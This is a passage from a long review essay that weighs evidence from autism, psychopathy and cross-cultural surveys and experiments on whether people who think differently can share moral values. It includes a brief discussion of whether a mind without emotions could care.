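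*Egocentrism, allocentrism, and Asperger syndrome* (2005) distinguishes two ways of understanding someone. An egocentric stance represents another person in relation to oneself ("you"), and an allocentric stance represents them independently of oneself ("he", "she" or "they"). The paper proposes that people with Asperger syndrome have trouble connecting the two. Such a person might worry about famine victims yet not realise that their own remark has just hurt a friend. An experiment that measured concern only through quick reactions to the friend would underestimate how much the person cares.

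If autistic people do feel concern for others, Kennett's examples can't show that reason alone motivates them to act morally. Bollard points out that Sinclair might have wanted to do what was right, to do whatever people normally do when somebody cries, or simply to comfort a person whose tears were upsetting. Only the first is Kant's motive. *Caring and Empathy* (Driver, 2010) quotes the philosopher Michael Slote, who suspects that the people in Kennett's examples mostly wanted to fit in or please others. The finding that autistic people gave about as much to charity alone as with someone watching is some evidence against Slote's suggestion. But it doesn't help us tell whether they gave out of duty or compassion, because either could lead someone to give in private.

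Bollard thinks that even Kant's kind of morality needs feeling, because a person has to notice that somebody is in trouble before they can reason about what to do. Kant advised people to visit sickrooms and debtors' prisons to strengthen their compassion. But if feeling matters only because it draws attention to need, something else might be able to replace it. Temple Grandin, an autistic scientist, has described building a mental library of "videos" of how people behave and replaying them to predict what others will do. This takes more effort than sympathy and probably misses more, but it can still reveal that someone needs help. It is harder to explain why a person who has noticed the need would want to do anything about it.

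### A feeling for order

Victoria McGeer's answer, in *Varieties of moral agency* (2008), is that they must care about something, though it need not be the other person's feelings. In Miller's account, the argument has these steps:

1. Autistic people have moral convictions although they lack the usual empathic connection with others.
2. Reason alone doesn't motivate anyone. People respect it because it helps them pursue things they already care about.
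3. Many autistic people have a strong desire for order, which leads them to look for clear rules and follow them.
4. So feeling still drives their morality, but the feeling is a desire for order and not empathy.

McGeer also suggests that moral agency draws on three kinds of concern: compassion for others, concern about social position and structure, and concern about one's place in some larger, "cosmic" order. These concerns develop to different degrees in different people, so there is more than one way of being moral. Psychopathic people seem to lack at least some of these concerns.

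The claim about order has reasonable support, since autistic children and adults judged breaches of custom more harshly than non-autistic people did. But a desire for order doesn't explain why autistic children object to hitting even when a teacher allows it. Many autistic people seem to have both a strong attachment to rules and ordinary concern about harm, so McGeer's first premise has the same weakness as Kennett's argument.

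Kennett replied that a concern for cosmic order might just be the same thing as reason, since rational creatures want to understand what they do and "to do what we can understand ourselves doing". Heidi Maibom objected that it isn't clear how caring about order would lead anyone to act morally. Someone can love railway timetables, for example, without caring about the passengers. Maibom also thought that a concern with social structure, rather than with cosmic order, could explain the love of order.

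Maibom also objects that McGeer relies on people's ability to see that some ends are worth pursuing, which is close to what Kennett means by respect for reasons. In *Modern sentimentalism is generally 'Kantian rationalism in sentimentalist clothes'* (2025), Scholten van Aschat considers whether this objection applies to modern sentimentalists generally. If seeing that an end is worthwhile is enough to make someone pursue it, a separate feeling may be unnecessary.

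Whether it is enough is partly an empirical question, which people with frontal brain injuries might help answer. Adina Roskies argued that some of these patients make sound moral judgments but have no motivation to act on them. As Miller recounts, Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied that Roskies relied mainly on one patient, known as EVR, who had reasoned about what other people should do and not about his own choices. They also suggested that EVR's behaviour reflected a general difficulty making decisions. Roskies answered that a loss of moral motivation could be part of that difficulty. That seems fair, but a patient who struggles with every kind of decision is a poor test of whether moral judgment in particular needs feeling to motivate people.

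### Reason without moral concern

Nichols (2002) drew on James Blair's finding that psychopathic patients had trouble telling moral rules from conventions. Sneddon (2011), in *Like-Minded*, describes Nichols as arguing that studies of psychopathy support Hume over Kant. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. If moral judgment comes from reason alone, anyone who reasons normally should make normal moral judgments.
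2. Psychopathic people reason normally.
3. They do not make normal moral judgments.
4. Their emotional responses to other people's suffering are abnormal.
5. So normal moral judgment depends on emotion as well as reason.

The evidence is weakest for the premise about moral judgment. According to Sackris, in *The Disunity of Moral Judgment*, Blair's 1995 study included only ten men classed as psychopathic, and just six of them failed to draw the distinction the way the comparison group did. Sackris reports that every later attempt to reproduce the result has failed, and cites a 2020 review of 25 years of research which concluded that psychopathic people appear as capable of moral judgment as anyone else. That conclusion may be slightly too strong, because offenders with little remorse or empathy did worse on one later version of the task. But any deficit is much smaller than the one Nichols's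 argument depends on. Blair's study has nevertheless been very influential. In *Dissolving the Moral-Conventional Distinction*, Sackris counts 1,830 citations of it and notes that philosophers have used the supposed moral incapacity of psychopathic people to argue both for and against rationalism.

Rationalists have mostly attacked the premise about reasoning. Maibom (2005), in *Moral unreason*, argues that psychopathic people have impaired practical reason, the ability to reason about what to do. Many of them act on impulse, ignore consequences and can't stick to a plan, even when this harms their own interests. If Maibom is right, a rationalist can blame their immorality on bad reasoning. Kennett (2006), in *Do psychopaths really threaten moral rationalism?*, likewise concludes that the evidence is compatible with rationalism.

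Zavaliy (2012) responds in *On Rational Amoralists* that calling amoral people irrational is either empirically false or conceptually problematic. It does seem false of a swindler who spends two years winning a widow's trust and then retires on her savings. Calling him irrational because he ignores the reasons her interests give him assumes the rationalist view of morality instead of providing evidence for it. Maibom's description fits the impulsive offenders common in prison studies better than it fits the swindler, which is a reason to study psychopathic people who have never been caught.

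One compromise is to treat reason and feeling as less separate. Coates (2017), in *Moral Rationalism and Psychopathy*, argues that rationalists should accept that psychopathic people's main problem is emotional, and treat emotion as part of how people respond to reasons. This fits the evidence better than claiming that psychopathic people just reason badly, but it gives up the idea that reasoning without feeling could be enough for moral concern, at least in humans.

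Nichols's argument is stronger if it is about concern instead of judgment. Psychopathic people mostly know what is wrong and reason about as well as others with similar intelligence, yet they give harm less weight. Sackris doubts that weak emotions could explain such a specific problem, because people also rely on feelings to choose food and clothes, and psychopathic people can do that. But the weakness might be limited to feelings about other people. In a 1997 experiment that Sackris describes, Blair and colleagues showed pictures to 18 psychopathic men convicted of murder or manslaughter. The men had weaker skin responses to crying faces than other offenders did, but responded normally to threats such as a shark's open mouth. If that is typical, a psychopathic man could have strong desires and fears of his own but be barely moved by other people's distress.

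### One disposition or several routes

These arguments leave two hypotheses about what makes someone value other people's welfare. The *single-disposition hypothesis* is that this concern comes from one disposition, a tendency to treat what happens to others as important. On this view, everything else about the mind can vary freely, such as how well someone reads faces or whether they think in pictures. The *several-routes hypothesis* is that compassion, respect for reasons and attachment to rules can each support much the same values, so a person who lacks one can rely on another.

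The single disposition need not be an emotion like the victim's. Driver points out that a doctor deciding which casualties to treat first has to suppress shared feelings that would otherwise be overwhelming. The doctor still cares who lives. Driver argues that a sentimentalist only has to say that moral people care about what is good, and that autistic people do care but have trouble finding out what others need.

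On this definition, it is unclear whether Kennett's respect for reasons is a separate route. Someone who treats a stranger's pain as a reason to act, as they do their own, arguably already has the single disposition in an unemotional form. McGeer's desire for order is a clearer example of a separate route, because a person could have it without giving any weight to anyone's welfare.

The contrast between autism and psychopathy can't decide between the hypotheses, because the two groups differ in more than one respect.

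| | Strong attachment to rules or principles | Weak attachment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary concern for others | Many autistic people | Kind but impulsive people |
| Very little concern for others | The case that would decide | Many psychopathic people |

Autistic people's values could come from their concern for others, their principles or both. Psychopathic people could lack those values because they lack concern or because they lack principles. People who have felt little for others since childhood but take principles seriously would help show which of the two matters.

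Nobody seems to have studied such a group directly, and the nearest evidence is mixed. Libertarian men have firm principles and report less empathic concern than liberal men, but they also put less weight on other people's welfare. This suggests that principles don't fully replace concern, although most libertarians are far from lacking concern altogether. On the other hand, the autistic people in Brewer and colleagues' experiment seemed to rely less on emotion in their moral judgments, perhaps because they used rules instead. But judging whether a remark is acceptable requires no sacrifice, so the experiment is better evidence that people can reach moral judgments in different ways than that they can come to care about others in different ways.

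### A mind without human emotions

Under the single-disposition hypothesis, if caring requires human emotion, a mind without emotions could learn what people value and predict their moral judgments, but would not share their values. If caring only means giving weight to others' welfare in one's choices, that mind could share those values even if it worked very differently in other ways. In both cases, no amount of intelligence or rule-following would make up for lacking the disposition to care.

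*Desire homuncularism*, a talk abstract, builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's late suggestion that a genuine mind must be made of parts that themselves care in simpler ways. If so, complex desires about the world would have to be built out of simpler ones, and an AI system whose parts have nothing at stake might not really care about anything. The studies of autism and psychopathy don't test this conjecture about what minds are made of.

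The several-routes hypothesis gives more reason for hope about a mind without emotions, because such a mind could get its values from principles. *Compassionate and cognitively diverse* defends a similar view about people. On Kant's view, compassionate feelings aren't strictly necessary for virtue, so a friend who lacks them may still be virtuous. Most of us would still rather a friend visited us in hospital out of affection than because it was the right thing to do.

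Even if several sources of moral concern produce the same values in ordinary life, they would probably produce different ones in unusual situations. *Responsible Agency and the Importance of Moral Audience* argues that applying rules consistently can help autistic people avoid being corrupted when those around them apply moral rules badly. An autistic clerk might refuse to backdate a form even when everyone else in the office has got used to doing it. The same firmness would do harm if the rule were cruel and the clerk had no other reason to question it. Compassion might lead a different clerk to break the cruel rule, but also to backdate the form for a colleague they like.

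The most informative observations would come from situations in which rules give no guidance or permit harm. Suppose an old woman's letters have been piling up outside her door for three days, and no rule requires her neighbour to knock. A neighbour who cares about her will probably check on her, while one who only likes order might tidy the letters or complain about them. Researchers could put people with equally low concern for others in comparable situations, where nobody is watching and helping requires some sacrifice. If those with stronger principles helped more, even where they had never learned a rule about helping, that would support the several-routes hypothesis. If principles made a difference only where a familiar rule applied, that would favour the single-disposition hypothesis.

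## Surveys of values across countries

International surveys compare populations that differ in language, religion, schooling and politics, and probably in habits of thought. If values depended heavily on how people learn to think, one might expect people in Lagos, Osaka and Helsinki to want very different things. The surveys did not measure thinking style, so they can show how much values vary between populations but not whether differences in thinking cause that variation.

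### A common order of values

*Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared how people in 63 nations ranked Schwartz's ten basic values. Respondents rated specific values, such as honesty or wealth, from −1 ("opposed to my principles") to 7 ("of supreme importance"). The data came from roughly representative samples of adults in 13 nations, about 14,000 schoolteachers in 56 nations and about 19,000 college students in 54.

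Among the adults, benevolence came first. Self-direction and universalism tied for second, followed by security, conformity, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, tradition and power. Teachers and students produced nearly the same order, with benevolence first and power last. Schwartz and Bardi compared each nation's ten averages with those of the other nations. The typical correlation was 0.92 for the representative samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students.

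The main exceptions were the black African samples and the students from Fiji and the Philippines, who all put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little weight. The questionnaire worked poorly in some of these places, perhaps because people there were not used to rating abstract words on a numerical scale. But the African nations' averages correlated with one another at more than 0.9, which careless answers would not produce, so people there probably do rank their values differently.

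Schwartz and Bardi suggest that the common order of values reflects what groups need to survive. Families and villages need members who help one another, so parents everywhere teach benevolence early and often. Groups also need people who will work and solve problems, and they have to allow some personal pleasure or people stop contributing. If this is right, people who think quite differently could still share the order, because living together puts similar demands on all of them.

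*Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports the same order among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in Germany, Italy, Poland, Bulgaria, the United States and New Zealand. Seven-year-olds reason less abstractly than adults, so the order doesn't seem to require mature reasoning. However, the six countries are culturally fairly close.

People everywhere may rate benevolence above power because they know it sounds better. Schwartz and Bardi reply that, in Finland and Israel, people who tried harder to look good did not give higher value ratings, and that ratings predict behaviour such as voting and cooperation. These findings are good evidence that differences between individuals are real, but weaker evidence about the shared ranking, because neither test would detect everyone exaggerating their benevolence by the same amount.

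### How much of the variation lies between countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, examined three datasets, each based on a different questionnaire: 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities, and rejected strong claims that culture determines values.

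Their measure of a country's influence is a share of variance:

share between countries = variance between countries / (variance between countries + variance within countries)

According to the summary in *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018), country accounted on average for only 2 to 12 per cent of the variation in values among individuals. Even at 12 per cent, two people from the same country would typically differ 94 per cent as much as two people from different countries (√0.88 ≈ 0.94), and at 2 per cent they would differ 99 per cent as much.

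Values connected with autonomy, close relationships and competence were important nearly everywhere. Only conformity looked like a good candidate for a value that belongs to a shared national culture. It was also the value that most clearly set the African samples apart in Schwartz and Bardi's data.

Fischer and Schwartz ruled out two ways the surveys might have hidden national differences. People might compare themselves with their neighbours, so that a dutiful person in a very dutiful country reports being only average. People in some countries might also use the rating scale differently.

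Random error can also lower the measured share of variation that lies between countries, because it adds to the variation within countries but mostly cancels out in national averages. If 40 per cent of the variation in answers were noise, a measured share of 12 per cent would correspond to a true share of 20 per cent (0.12 / 0.6), and most of the variation would still lie within countries.

### Overlap between groups

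*A New Way to Look at the Data*, the paper that compared trust in science across countries, also compared groups on a much wider range of values and attitudes. Hanel and colleagues used World Values Survey answers from 86,272 people in 60 countries. Their 22 measures included Schwartz's ten values, trust in other people and attitudes to sexual behaviour.

They converted d into the overlap between two groups' curves, which they call the *percentage of common responses*, and did this on every measure for all 1,770 pairs of the sixty countries. Because this conversion assumes bell curves, they also counted matching answers directly, and the two methods differed by only about 2 percentage points on average.

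| Groups compared | Average common responses | Lowest result for any pair |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 84% | 6%: Pakistan against the Netherlands and Sweden, on personal and sexual behaviour |
| Religions | 91% | 66%: Evangelicals and Hindus, on domestic violence |
| Levels of education | 96% | 74%: lowest and highest, on personal and sexual behaviour |
| Income groups | 96% | 79%: second-lowest and highest, on left-right politics |
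| Age groups | 96% | 65%: oldest and youngest, on stimulation |
| Sexes | 97% | 90%: on stimulation |

Education is the closest of these to a difference in thinking, since schooling trains people to reason abstractly. The average of 96 per cent somewhat overstates the similarity, because it includes comparisons between people at neighbouring levels of schooling, who would be similar anyway. But the answers of people with no formal education and people with degrees mostly overlapped, even on the measure where they differed most.

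The averages also cover only one measure at a time, and small differences add up across measures. The average d between countries was 0.39, and two countries that differed by that much on each of 22 uncorrelated measures would overlap by only 36 per cent across all of them. The real measures are correlated, so the typical combined overlap is probably higher, but for any two countries it can't exceed the overlap on the measure where they differ most.

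Small differences in average values can matter too. Hanel and colleagues point out that a country's average score on values such as self-direction correlates at more than 0.6 with how peaceful or democratic the country is. Either could be the cause, since people who have lived under a dictatorship may learn not to expect much independence.

### Similar groups of people who disagree

Two groups can give similar answers even when the people within each group disagree, so these results do not show that people agree about values. Suppose that in each of two villages of 100 people, 50 rate obedience in children 6 out of 6 and the other 50 rate it 1. The villages have identical averages and 100 per cent common responses, but two people picked at random from the same village will be five points apart about half the time.

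Real answers are rarely so divided, but the same thing happens when answers follow a bell curve. Two people picked at random differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. About 57 per cent of such pairs differ by more than 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists call a large difference when it is between the averages of two groups.

High correlations between national averages don't show that individuals agree either. Suppose each person's ten ratings correlate at only 0.3 with a common order, and the rest is personal taste. Two strangers' ratings would correlate at about 0.09 (0.3 × 0.3), but the averages of two samples of 200 people would correlate at about 0.95, because personal tastes largely cancel out. Schwartz and Bardi's correlations of around 0.9 are compatible with a lot of disagreement between individuals.

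Most variation in values lies within countries, so a person's country makes little difference to what they value, and compatriots differ a good deal. Even people with similar upbringings can evidently have quite different priorities. These differences are mostly of degree, though, because people tend to rate nearly all of Schwartz's values as at least somewhat important. Someone who ranks achievement above benevolence, for example, usually still cares about their friends.

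People are also poor judges of what their compatriots value. *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased* (Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues, 2018) studied 1,763 people in Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom. Participants underestimated how much their compatriots cared about the values people rate highest and overestimated how much they cared about those rated lowest. The researchers conclude that other people are less selfish than we tend to think. But they compared participants' guesses with what compatriots said about themselves, so some of the gap may come from people exaggerating their own virtues.

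### Culture outside individual minds

Wide disagreement within countries fits poorly with the common idea that a culture is a set of meanings its members share. In response, Shalom Schwartz proposed in 2014 that a society's culture is a system of norms that exists outside individual minds. This system underlies institutions such as schools, courts and workplaces, and people experience it as pressure to behave in certain ways.

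A clerk who places little value on obedience may still stand when the director enters, because the office promotes people who stand. A survey of the clerk's values would miss this norm, and someone watching the clerk would wrongly conclude that the clerk values obedience highly.

This idea helps explain how countries with overlapping values can have very different laws and customs. But it is compatible with almost any amount of disagreement among individuals, so surveys of individuals can't do much to test it. Researchers would need to measure the norms separately, for example from laws or schoolbooks, and check whether the norms predict conduct better than people's own values do.

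### The same words and different cases

People may also endorse the same abstract value but disagree about what it requires. Hanel, Maio and colleagues describe earlier research in which Turkish people valued equality as much as people in other European countries but were less supportive of equality between men and women. In most of the other countries, people who valued equality more also tended to support gender equality more, but in Turkey the relationship was slightly negative.

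Suppose two fathers both give equality the highest rating. One leaves his land to his sons and daughters in equal shares. The other divides it equally among his sons and doesn't think his daughters have a claim. The ratings show how important the word is to each father, but not whom he counts as an equal or which value he would choose if equality conflicted with tradition.

To see how common such differences are, Hanel and colleagues asked 630 people, mostly students, in north-east Brazil, south-west India and south Wales to name situations in which particular values mattered. The study covered 23 values, and about 30 to 40 people per country answered for each. The researchers did not ask participants to rate the values, so their premise that people in different countries hold similar values in the abstract comes from earlier surveys.

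The researchers expected clear national differences but found few. Only two of the examples that participants gave of values differed in frequency between countries by more than 50 percentage points. For protecting the environment, 62 per cent of the Brazilian participants mentioned putting rubbish in a bin, compared with 3 per cent of the Indian participants. For creativity, 57 per cent of the British participants mentioned art, compared with 6 per cent of the Indian participants. Most examples varied widely within each country.

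In a second study, 427 Brazilian and 250 British students matched behaviours to values. The Brazilians reliably chose the intended value for 94 of 138 behaviours, and the British for 110 of 137. Both groups could often recognise examples that people in their own country had rarely mentioned. British students knew that saving water protects the environment, although people in dry north-east Brazil had mentioned it more often than people in rainy Wales.

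In one exception, 83 per cent of the British students connected "living your own life and not following the crowd" with freedom, while 84 per cent of the Brazilians connected it with self-discipline. In another, most British students connected travelling with freedom, while most Brazilians connected it with pleasure.

Hanel and colleagues conclude that people in different countries connect values with behaviour in similar ways. That seems right in the sense that students don't differ greatly across countries, but the study could easily have missed smaller differences. Many of the Indian answers, which were written in English by people with another first language, were also hard to interpret. The second study did not include India.

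Recognising an example of a value is also easier than settling a conflict between values. Both fathers might agree that dividing land equally is an example of equality, then disagree about whether equality matters more than keeping the farm in one piece. This may be why the lowest overlaps between countries in the World Values Survey concerned particular acts, such as abortion or a man beating his wife. Rwandans found wife-beating more acceptable than people in any other country did, and their responses overlapped with those of Swedes by only 28 per cent. Even so, the average Rwandan response was on the unjustifiable side of the scale.

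### Moral concerns in 19 nations

The revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire has items on both general concerns and particular practices. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* reports scores from about 205 people in each of the 19 nations where the developers tested the questionnaire, chosen to reflect their country's mix of ages, sexes and political views. The new version divides fairness into equality, which is mostly about people having similar incomes, and proportionality, which is about people getting what they have earned. It also renames sanctity "purity".

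Scores run from 1 to 5. The share of variation between nations is a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads. The last column gives the paper's own estimate of the share of variation between Christians, Muslims and people with no religion.

| Foundation | Lowest national average | Highest national average | Between nations | Between religious groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 3.03 (Japan) | 4.38 (Egypt) | 14% | 8% |
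| Equality | 2.27 (Japan) | 3.56 (Egypt) | 10% | 9% |
| Proportionality | 3.14 (Japan) | 4.37 (Egypt) | 15% | 7% |
| Loyalty | 2.66 (Japan) | 4.42 (Egypt) | 19% | 24% |
| Authority | 2.67 (Japan) | 4.21 (Nigeria) | 17% | 22% |
| Purity | 2.51 (Ireland) | 4.19 (Egypt) | 31% | 46% |

Japanese respondents had the lowest average on five of the six foundations, although these cover very different concerns. They may simply have been more reluctant than others to say that a statement describes them extremely well. Without Japan, differences between nations account for about 7 per cent of the variation in care, rather than 14 per cent. In all 19 nations, including Japan, people scored higher on care than on purity.

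Purity varies most, but it is also the hardest to compare. A comparison is fair only if people with the same level of concern give much the same answers wherever they live. The researchers checked whether each item's baseline, the answer expected from someone with a given level of concern, was the same across nations. About 5 per cent of the baselines differed for care and nearly 40 per cent for purity, well above the 25 per cent that the researchers treat as acceptable. The national differences in purity are still probably partly real, because several of its items concern chastity and sex, where the World Values Survey also found the widest disagreement between countries.

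The paper concludes that moral values differ more between religions than between nations. The table supports this for purity, loyalty and authority, but not for care or proportionality. Religion and nation are also hard to separate, since over 94 per cent of the samples from Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia were Muslim.

Nations also differed in which moral concerns went together. Among Americans, care and equality form one cluster and the other four foundations form another, so how much someone cares about suffering does little to predict how loyal they are. In 16 of the 19 nations, all six foundations formed a single cluster, and people who scored high on one tended to score high on the rest. Some of this could come from people who agree with every statement, because all the items are worded so that agreement raises the score. But if the difference is real, the links between thinking style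 and particular moral concerns found among the mostly liberal visitors to YourMorals.org may not hold in places like Kenya or Egypt.

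## Experiments and ethnographic records across cultures

Cultural psychologists have come closer than the surveys to testing whether thinking style and values vary together. In *Culture and Systems of Thought*, Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001) argued that Westerners tend to think analytically, picking out an object, assigning it to a category and applying that category's rules. They argued that East Asians tend to think holistically, attending to the whole scene and explaining events by the relationships within it. In one common task, people see a cow, a chicken and some grass, and say which two belong together. An analytic thinker pairs the cow with the chicken because both are animals, while a holistic thinker pairs the cow with the grass because cows eat it.

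Nisbett and colleagues trace the difference to social life. They argue that people who depend on a close-knit group learn to watch how everyone relates to everyone else, and that this habit spreads to how they see other things, such as cows and grass. If so, thinking style should correlate with *social orientation*, or how far people see themselves as separate from others (independent) or bound up with them (interdependent). Social orientation is close to values such as loyalty and conformity, though it isn't a value itself.

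### Cultures and the individuals in them

Jinkyung Na and colleagues (2010) used ten measures of social orientation and ten of analytic and holistic thinking. Both sets distinguished between cultures and between social classes in the expected way. But Gonzalez, one of the researchers, reports in a summary, *If you find a correlation at the cultural level* (2011), that within a group, people who scored as interdependent on one measure were hardly more likely to do so on another. The thinking measures did not correlate with each other either. So there seems to be no general trait of holistic thinking on which individuals can be ranked, or which could shape what they care about.

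A correlation between groups need not hold among the people in them, and assuming that it does is called the *ecological fallacy*. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea to at least 1939, although people usually credit the sociologist William Robinson. In 1950, Robinson showed that American states with more immigrants had higher literacy, even though immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants tended to settle in states where most other people could read.

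Suppose that in one country 70 per cent of people pair the cow with the grass and 70 per cent put family before career, while in another country of the same size both figures are 30 per cent. Suppose too that the two habits are unrelated within each country. The national averages are then perfectly correlated, but the correlation among individuals is zero within each country and only 0.16 when everyone is pooled. The countries' schools, religions or inheritance laws could have produced both averages without either habit causing the other.

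Uskul, Hanel and colleagues, in *Differences and Similarities in Psychological Characteristics between Cultural Groups Circum Mediterranean*, found the same lack of coherence among 2,228 people from Spain, Italy, Greece, Turkey, Cyprus, Lebanon and Egypt. Across the measures of thinking style, social orientation and self-image, correlations within groups averaged between 0.08 and 0.09, ignoring sign. Chance would produce an average of about 0.05 in a sample of 250 people. The thinking tasks correlated no better with one another than with the other measures.

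Of the nine pairs of groups that Uskul and colleagues compared, the Greek and Turkish samples differed most, but neither was consistently more holistic in its thinking. Greek participants more often explained behaviour by the situation, while Turkish participants more often grouped objects by their relationships. The two groups differed much more in their personal values about honour, face and dignity, by an average of 0.93 standard deviations, so their distributions overlapped by only 64 per cent. Turkish participants put more weight on honour and face, and Greek participants on dignity. Schwartz's ten values do not include honour, so surveys that rely on them may make neighbouring countries look more alike than they are.

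Noisy tasks probably don't fully explain the low correlations. Na, Grossmann and colleagues (2020), in *Culture and personality revisited*, again found negligible correlations, this time among 233 Americans and 433 Japanese people. They then tested 485 Americans and Canadians twice, a month apart, and found that each person's pattern of scores was fairly stable. People seem to have lasting habits of thought that don't fit on a single scale from analytic to holistic.

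The contrast between East and West is also less secure than it once seemed. Lacko, Čeněk and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Geography of Thought Across Eleven Countries*, asked 993 university students to spot a small shape inside a pattern or recognise a large shape made of small ones. Countries with a reputation for holistic or analytic thinking did not consistently show it. Filipino students' results closely resembled those of Slovakian students, according to the University of the Philippines' *Multi-site study finds no clear proof that “Western” respondents favor analytic thinking* (2026). *Cross-cultural analysis of eye-movement patterns in visual scene perception* tracked where 408 people looked in photographs, and did not find the expected order of countries either. However, Setionago (2026), in *East Asian countries lead the world in embracing contradiction and change*, describes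 research in which East Asian countries did stand out. Both results could be right, because accepting that two opposing claims may both have merit is quite different from spotting a shape.

Within a culture, a person's habits of perceiving and categorising seem to be only weakly related to how closely they feel tied to others. This mildly supports the idea that people who think differently can share values. But differences such as whether someone pairs a cow with grass or with a chicken are small, and they hardly amount to different kinds of mind.

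### When a mistake is an excuse

Experiments with stories show how people judge particular acts, which surveys of abstract values mostly leave out. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, told stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small traditional communities that lived by foraging, herding or gardening, and the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine. In one story, a man at a market takes somebody else's bag, either on purpose or because he mistakes it for his own. In others, someone poisons a village well, hits another person or eats forbidden food. Like the story of Janet and the jellyfish, these stories separate what a person meant from what happened. Some versions didn't mention the man's intention and instead gave him a reason for or against the act, such as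 a bag with valuables in it or one with nothing worth stealing.

Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the man's reputation. Across all ten societies, intending the act or having a motive for it multiplied the odds of a one-step harsher rating by about five. The multiplier was about 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning the well and only 1.5 for eating forbidden food.

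The effect of intentions on moral judgments also varied between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and there was no significant overall effect among the Himba, who herd livestock in Namibia, or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. In some places, people judged a man who put poison in the well by mistake almost as harshly as one who did it deliberately. But the results for any one society are imprecise, because each had only about 32 participants and each participant heard one of four versions of the story, so only about eight people per society would have judged each version. The evidence that societies vary is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular community ignores intentions.

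Barrett and colleagues also asked about six versions of a story in which one man hits another. Every society largely excused him if he was defending himself, or if the other man stood between him and a bucket he needed to put out a fire. No society excused him if he sincerely believed that hitting weak people toughens them up. Being insane or wrongly thinking he was breaking up a fight was a good excuse in Los Angeles but no excuse on Yasawa.

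Researchers suspected that autistic adults judged accidents harshly because they had trouble taking other people's beliefs into account, but that explanation doesn't work well for a whole society. Barrett and Saxe (2021), in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, point out that even the people of Yasawa excused self-defence, which depends on a person's reasons for hitting. They also describe the Ku Waru of Papua New Guinea, who say that nobody can know another person's mind and who seldom mention other people's thoughts to their children. Yet Ku Waru parents and children talk about lying and deceit more than North American families do, so they evidently think about minds a good deal.

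People may punish a mistake for other reasons. Where water is scarce, putting any powder in a well may seem reckless, whatever the man believed about it. Villagers may also demand compensation to prevent a feud, without implying that anyone was wicked. Americans do something similar when they fine a driver who didn't know the speed limit, or make a company pay for an accident nobody could have foreseen.

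Barrett and Saxe conclude that no society disregards intentions altogether in moral judgment, which is well supported. Their claim that the role of intentions varies mainly between situations is less secure, because it rests partly on a statistic that captures how harshly each society judges each kind of act, regardless of intent. The more relevant figures, from the original analysis, show that the weight given to intentions varied about as much between societies (a variance of 0.26) as between acts (0.25), with a further 0.23 from particular combinations of society and act. Culture and context therefore seem to matter to a similar degree.

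Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, found that people in Madagascar understand the role of intention well, even in cases of incest. Someone who accidentally kills a neighbour's chicken apologises and replaces it, while someone who does it deliberately may face a village assembly and have to pay extra. But many Malagasy people also believe that incest brings crop failures and deaths even if the couple didn't know they were related, and the whole community has to help repair the damage. An anthropologist who had asked only about incest might have mistakenly concluded that the Malagasy don't care about intentions.

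### Sacrificing one person to save several

Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, compared three versions of the trolley problem. In the first, someone can divert the trolley to a side track, where it will kill one worker instead of five. In the second, the side track loops back to the five, so they survive only if the trolley hits the one worker and stops. The third is the footbridge case. About 81 per cent of participants accepted the first sacrifice, 72 per cent the second and 51 per cent the third, and the order was the same in every country.

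The share of people who accepted each sacrifice varied across countries. People were less willing to sacrifice someone in countries with low relational mobility, where it is hard to leave old friends and partners and find new ones. Awad and colleagues suggest that refusing to sacrifice anyone reassures the people around you that you won't sacrifice them, which matters more when those relationships are hard to replace. But *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of such sacrifices among a horticultural population in Nicaragua. Small farming communities tend to be close-knit, so by this reasoning they should be especially reluctant. This single exception suggests that the explanation is incomplete, though it doesn't refute a pattern across 42 countries.

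Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) tested which details affect people's judgments of dilemmas about killing one man to save others, using about 27,500 participants in 45 countries. In every group of countries, people objected more to pushing the man with one's own hands than to killing him without direct physical force. In Western countries, the objection to using force was stronger when the death was the means of saving the others than when it was a side effect, but the evidence for this difference was inconclusive elsewhere. Bago and colleagues found no strong link between how individualistic or collectivist people were and how they answered.

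As with psychopathy, the answers don't show whether people who accept a sacrifice care more about the five or are less troubled by killing the one. Shared reluctance to push someone is better evidence of a common response to harm than of a common view about how to weigh lives.

The Moral Machine, an online game about self-driving cars, produced far more data. Awad and colleagues (2018) collected almost 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. In each round, the car's brakes have failed and the player chooses who dies. The car might swerve into three elderly pedestrians, or carry on into a barrier and kill a mother and child inside. The characters vary in number, age, sex, fitness and social status. Some are pets, and some pedestrians are crossing against the light. Because each scene combines several of these features at random, the researchers could estimate how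 much each feature affected the choices.

The strongest preferences overall were for saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries differed mostly in the strength of these preferences. A group of mostly Asian countries had a weaker preference for saving the young, and a group of mostly Latin American countries had a weaker preference for saving people over pets. Players from countries with weak legal institutions were more lenient toward jaywalkers. Players from more unequal countries had a stronger preference for saving an executive over a homeless person.

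These are correlations between countries, so they don't show that an individual who approves of inequality would run over the homeless person. The players were also volunteers, disproportionately young men, and the game never let them say that age or status shouldn't matter. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added an option to treat the two sides equally, most people chose it when the sides differed in features such as sex or social status. The original game may therefore have made slight leanings that many players would have preferred not to act on look like moral preferences.

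### Dividing money

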